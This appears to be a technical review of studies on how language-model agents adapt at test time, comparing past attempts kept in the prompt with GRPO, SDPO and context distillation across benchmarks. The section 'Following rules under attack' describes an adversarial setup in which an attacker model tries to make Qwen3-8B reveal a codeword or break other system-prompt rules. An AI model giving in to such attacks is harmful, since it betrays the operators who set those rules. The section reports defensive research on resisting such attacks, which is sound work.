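*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks in four environments. The tasks were 22 bug reports for xarray, a Python library; 21 file-handling jobs in AppWorld's simulated apps; 22 temperature measurements in a text-based laboratory; and 44 faulty queries to one financial database. Tasks in the same environment have a lot in common, such as the layout of the code or the database, so a model that remembers earlier tasks should do better on later ones.

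The model worked through the tasks in each environment in five random orders. It made 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers counted the successes before it learned from them. It then learned from those attempts and a second batch of 16. The scores therefore measure how much earlier tasks helped with a new one.

For non-parametric revision, a program copied whole past attempts into the prompt, including the model's actions, the environment's responses and the result. The best version kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding attempts once they filled about 76,000 tokens.

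For parametric revision, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Instead of PPO's value function, GRPO uses several attempts at the same task to estimate what score to expect. If attempt $i$ out of $k$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$
A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j.
$$

Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 gives each success an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 fail with the same reward, every advantage is zero, so they give GRPO no training signal.

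The researchers also tried self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which is related to the method that learns from users' messages. In SDPO, the teacher is a slowly changing copy of the model. This copy is given a successful attempt at the same task or, if there is none, feedback such as the number of tests passed.

| Success rate (%) | xarray | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
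| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Past attempts in the prompt | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Past attempts and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

The prompt helped more than GRPO, even though it held at most one attempt per task and GRPO trained on all 32. GRPO alone did as well only on the database.

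Adding GRPO to the best prompt method raised the average by 2.2 points, which is weak evidence by itself. The average rose in four of the five task orders, and one order accounted for more than half of the gain. But GRPO also added 1.1 to 6.3 points under three other rules for choosing which attempts to keep. In single runs on two larger environments, it added 6.4 and 4.3 points. SDPO raised the average under two of the four rules and lowered it under the other two.

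### Skipped checks

With past attempts in its prompt, the model spent less time looking things up. In AppWorld, it almost stopped reading the apps' documentation, because the earlier attempts already showed how to use them. It also began to skip steps that it needed for the task at hand. On the last database task of one run, none of its 16 attempts queried the database before submitting an answer. All 16 did so without adaptation, and all 16 did so with GRPO alone. (Every attempt failed anyway, because the grader expected the rows in an order that the task hadn't specified.)

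Another task was to split a $119 electricity bill equally between the user and three roommates. In one attempt, the model with past attempts in its prompt but no GRPO training asked each roommate for $31.25 and finished without checking. That amount would be right for a bill of $125, so it may have come from an earlier version of the task. After GRPO training, the model calculated $29.75 and read the payment requests back before finishing. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 without the training.

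GRPO rewards checks only indirectly. An attempt that skips a check and gets the answer wrong scores below the group's average, so training makes such attempts less likely. Across the four environments, GRPO restored many of the skipped checks but not the unnecessary lookups. Mirtaheri and colleagues don't claim that the checks caused the higher scores. The electricity bill example supports their caution, since only 7 of the 16 successful attempts read the requests back.

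### Following rules under attack

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, found that training worked far better than text in the prompt. They gave Qwen3-8B a system prompt with several rules, such as never revealing a codeword and always writing formal English. Another language model played a user who tried to make it break a rule, with three tries per scenario and a revised approach after each failure. A program checked the answers against the rules.

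The model went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. The table gives the share of scenarios in which it kept every rule, averaged over nine runs. "Later scenarios" are ones the model had not yet reached. Forgetting is the average drop from a group's best score to its score at the end.

| Method (%) | Later scenarios | All scenarios, at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 27.2 | – |
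| Past attacks in the prompt | 28.3 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 75.2 | 4.2 |

REINFORCE++ is a policy-gradient method that, unlike PPO, has no value function. SDPO's 75.2% includes scenarios the model had trained on, so its 61.2% on later scenarios is a better measure of its performance on new attacks. That 61.2% is still more than twice the result for in-context learning.

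A company can't rerun a real conversation 16 times from the same point, so Fallah and colleagues ruled out GRPO and used each scenario once. They put the model's answers in a replay buffer, a store of up to 512 recent examples from which training repeatedly draws at random. Replay is used here mainly to get several training updates out of each answer, rather than to prevent forgetting. The examples expire after a set number of updates.

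The limit is needed because the model keeps changing, so its stored answers become less like what it would write now. Training corrects for this by comparing an answer's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it, but the correction becomes unreliable when the two probabilities differ greatly.

| Updates before an example expires | 1 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++, final success (%) | 31.2 | 35.8 | 43.9 | Collapsed |
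| SDPO, final success (%) | 45.3 | 52.1 | 68.4 | 75.2 |

Replay therefore accounts for much, but not all, of SDPO's success. Even when examples were discarded after one update, SDPO did much better than putting past attacks in the prompt.

### New domains, changed facts and drift

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* covers more methods and more kinds of change. The researchers applied eight methods to Qwen3-8B: two that rewrite the prompt (GEPA and ACE), four that train all the weights, and two that compress text into a small trained component or temporary weight changes.

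In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved quickly on finance, by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE followed the same pattern. The steadiest method was a form of self-distillation that keeps the model close to its own outputs from the previous stage. It was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above where they started.

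The test put prompting at a disadvantage because each stage rewrote the previous stage's prompt and kept whichever version did best on the current task alone. A developer who can tell a finance question from a biology question could keep a separate prompt for each. The result is therefore stronger evidence against overwriting one general prompt than against storing corrections as text.

The researchers took changed facts from differences between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. GEPA scored highest on these facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO learned some of the changes without a drop in its score on unchanged facts.

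The paper's appendix undermines much of this. Many of the "changes" were only new formatting or reordered lists, and the scoring gave no credit for nearly correct answers. After the researchers removed these cases and allowed partial credit, self-distillation no longer reduced accuracy on the unchanged facts, but it didn't teach the model the new ones either. In the last month, GRPO and the method labelled SDPO scored about 0.22, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, a small gain from a single run. It is also unclear whether the 50 changed facts in each test were among the 500 used for training.

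The SDPO in this study does not appear to be the method that Mirtaheri and Fallah tested. The main text calls it "sequential DPO", and the appendix describes training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, as in DPO. But the study cites the paper that introduced self-distillation policy optimization, and elsewhere groups SDPO with distillation methods. Unless the description of the training is mistaken, these SDPO results are not evidence about the method that did so well in *CLaaS*.

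The drift test used companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020. The model had to predict whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on future years, while self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy. That figure can cover only one future year, and each year had only 50 test reports, so it would mean 31 correct answers out of 50. Coin flips would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

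Prompt methods didn't always degrade. In a simulated Gmail account, where each step depended on the previous one, ACE raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate from zero to 40.0%, but it used successful examples from a larger model, so the two gains aren't comparable.

### Benchmarks that favour stored text

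Fan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?*, had models answer questions as characters in *Hamlet*, with the names changed to make the play harder to recognise. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored 58.0% with all the earlier scenes in its prompt and 47.0% with a summary. It scored 25.6% with the scenes trained into a LoRA adapter and 21.9% with knowledge editing, which changes specific facts stored in a model.

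The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because no single weighting of the three kinds of questions produces both the 58.0% and the 25.6%.

| Questions about | Scenes in the prompt | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| The character's own identity | 74.2% | 69.1% |
| Events | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| Changing relationships | 43.7% | 22.7% |

The simple averages are about 59% for the prompt and 48% for training. The prompt was better on all three, but the difference was large only for relationships, which may be harder to learn through training because they depend on several scenes at once. Another model graded the answers against reference answers, which adds some uncertainty.

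In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but no method that changes weights. In one of their six tasks, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. For example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, someone reorganises the database, and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

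A strong model can score well without learning anything, so they measure gain. If $r_0$ is a system's average score when it starts every question afresh, $r_1$ its score when it keeps its experience and $r_{\max}$ the best possible score, the gain is

$$
g = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_{\max} - r_0}.
$$

A system that improves from 40 to 55 out of 100 has a gain of 25%, because it achieved 15 of the 60 points available. The best gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the prompt. The same model reached 18.2% when it kept its own notes instead. ACE reached 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80 for a full run. The models often kept wrong early conclusions even when feedback contradicted them. A complete history preserves the evidence against a wrong conclusion but doesn't ensure that the model acts on it.

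### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in what the model had to improve and in what the prompt gave it to work with.

| Comparison | What had to improve | What the prompt contained | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | Knowledge of one environment | Whole attempts, up to 76,000 tokens | Prompt |
| Fan and colleagues | Knowledge of a story | All the earlier scenes | Prompt |
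| Fallah and colleagues | Obedience to rules the model already had | Attacks and verdicts, up to 20,000 tokens | Training |
| *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, new domains | Three separate skills | One prompt, rewritten at each stage | Training |

Much of the difference in results depends on whether the model lacks facts or has a faulty habit. A model that doesn't know how a database is organised can use a past attempt that shows it. In *CLaaS*, the model broke rules that were already in its prompt, so adding more text was unlikely to help. Fallah and colleagues add that an attacker only needs to get the model to break one rule, and that each scenario combines the rules differently. This makes old attacks a poor guide to new ones.

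However, not every habit needs training. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments, a written description of a user's preferred style worked immediately. A developer can test whether the model behaves correctly when given instructions in its prompt. If it does, prompting may be enough; otherwise, training is the more promising option.

The length of the stream explains less. SDPO was already doing very well on later scenarios after the first 20, so training didn't need a long stream to pull ahead. In-context learning also still worked when the prompt was full. On the xarray tasks, one version had room for attempts at only about three earlier tasks, yet it raised the success rate from 13.4% to 35.6%. Length may matter more over hundreds of tasks. GRPO caught up with the prompt in the database environment, which had twice as many tasks as the others, but one case isn't enough to be sure.

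More feedback per task did not mean better results. GRPO had 32 attempts at each task and did worse than the prompt, while SDPO won in *CLaaS* with a single run of each scenario. The content of the feedback may matter more. After a failure in *CLaaS*, the teacher received an explanation that the user's message was an attack and that the system prompt took priority. Mirtaheri and colleagues' teacher often received only a count of passed tests. This difference could help explain why SDPO succeeded in *CLaaS* and failed in their study, although Mirtaheri and colleagues also used much longer tasks and didn't reuse old attempts.

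Part of the disagreement may come from a weak prompt in *CLaaS*. It contained the attacks and the verdicts but not the model's own earlier answers, so it included no examples of a successful defence. Fallah and colleagues could test this by adding full successful conversations and allowing as many tokens as Mirtaheri and colleagues did. Until someone does, the 24.1% result for one way of using the prompt doesn't establish a limit on what prompts can do.

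The four comparisons in the table above used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Larger models may make better use of a long history, which would favour prompting. The comparisons also mostly measured outcomes that a program could check, rather than users' opinions. To learn from users' opinions, GRPO would need either ratings of several answers to the same request, which users rarely give, or a reward model, which brings back the risk of overoptimisation.

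According to *MemoryBench* (2025), most earlier memory tests examined whether a system could find information in long conversations and didn't simulate learning from user feedback. Existing tests also don't show whether a system can combine a new fact with what it already knows or recognise when an old belief is out of date, according to *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*.

### Correcting in the prompt first and training later

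A developer can combine the two methods by first giving the model a correction as text, then training it into the weights once it has proved useful. The usual technique is context distillation, which trains a model to answer without the text as it would with it.

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, repeat this over several rounds:

1. The current model works in its environment, and the developer collects records of its attempts.
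2. The model reads the records one by one and writes down general lessons.
3. Context distillation trains those lessons into the weights.
4. The developer releases the new model and collects fresh attempts.

The method needs no labels, rewards or reward model. Let $e$ be the notes, $x$ the situation so far and $y$ an answer the model writes without reading the notes. Training lowers the loss

$$
L(\phi) = E_{x,\,e,\,y}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<t})\Big)\right],
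$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_0$ is a fixed copy from the start of the round, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $y_{<t}$ is the part before token $t$. At each token, the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the copy that reads the notes.

Dong and colleagues used two simple games and removed the rules from the prompt. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid without stepping on holes, which are marked H. Suppose the model steps onto an H 50% of the time, but only 5% of the time after reading the note "avoid H". Training moves the probability without the note towards 5%, so the model no longer needs the note.

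| Model, game and material | Nothing added | In the prompt | Trained in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban, raw attempts | 7.5% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban, its own notes | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake, notes by Qwen3-4B | 7.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake, its own notes | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |

Training the notes into the model worked better than leaving them in the prompt. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because the model practises applying them in many situations. Adding more notes to the prompt eventually stopped helping. After training, however, the model could start a new set of notes from a higher level of performance, and scores rose again in later rounds. By the third round, the smaller model's answers in Frozen Lake were about 30% shorter.

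Raw attempts barely helped, although they worked well for Mirtaheri and for Asawa. This is probably because more than nine in ten of the Sokoban attempts failed, whereas Mirtaheri and colleagues' best method kept only successful ones. The smaller model benefited more from its own notes than from the larger model's. Tablan and colleagues found the reverse in banking, where Mistral did better with Claude's notes than with its own, so developers have reason to test both.

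The choice of training answers also matters. When Dong and colleagues trained the model on answers it had written with the notes, it became worse at following unrelated instructions. It largely kept that ability when trained on answers it had written without them, as expected from the earlier evidence on on-policy data.

These games are very different from ordinary use. The Frozen Lake grid has only nine squares. If the start and goal stay in opposite corners, as in the game's original rules, there are only 21 ways to place two holes, so the 128 test maps must repeat one another and probably repeat the training maps too. Sokoban allows far more layouts, so its smaller gains are better evidence of general learning.

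The method doesn't check whether notes are true. In a game, a wrong rule soon leads to bad results, but a wrong lesson about what a customer wants may go unnoticed, and training would make it much harder to remove. Developers should therefore test a correction in the prompt before training it in, including on requests where it shouldn't apply, and keep its original text after training. They could also train each new version from the original weights on the current notes, so that the next version won't include any bad notes they've deleted. Dong and colleagues instead started each round from the previous round's model.

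Combining trained weights with stored text also makes deletion harder. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a model that had adapted using both a trained adapter and stored attempts, and retested it on xarray tasks it had already seen. It solved 43.8% with both, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the stored attempts alone. The adapter had learned to work with the stored text in the prompt, so a developer who deletes some of that text has to test the trained model again.
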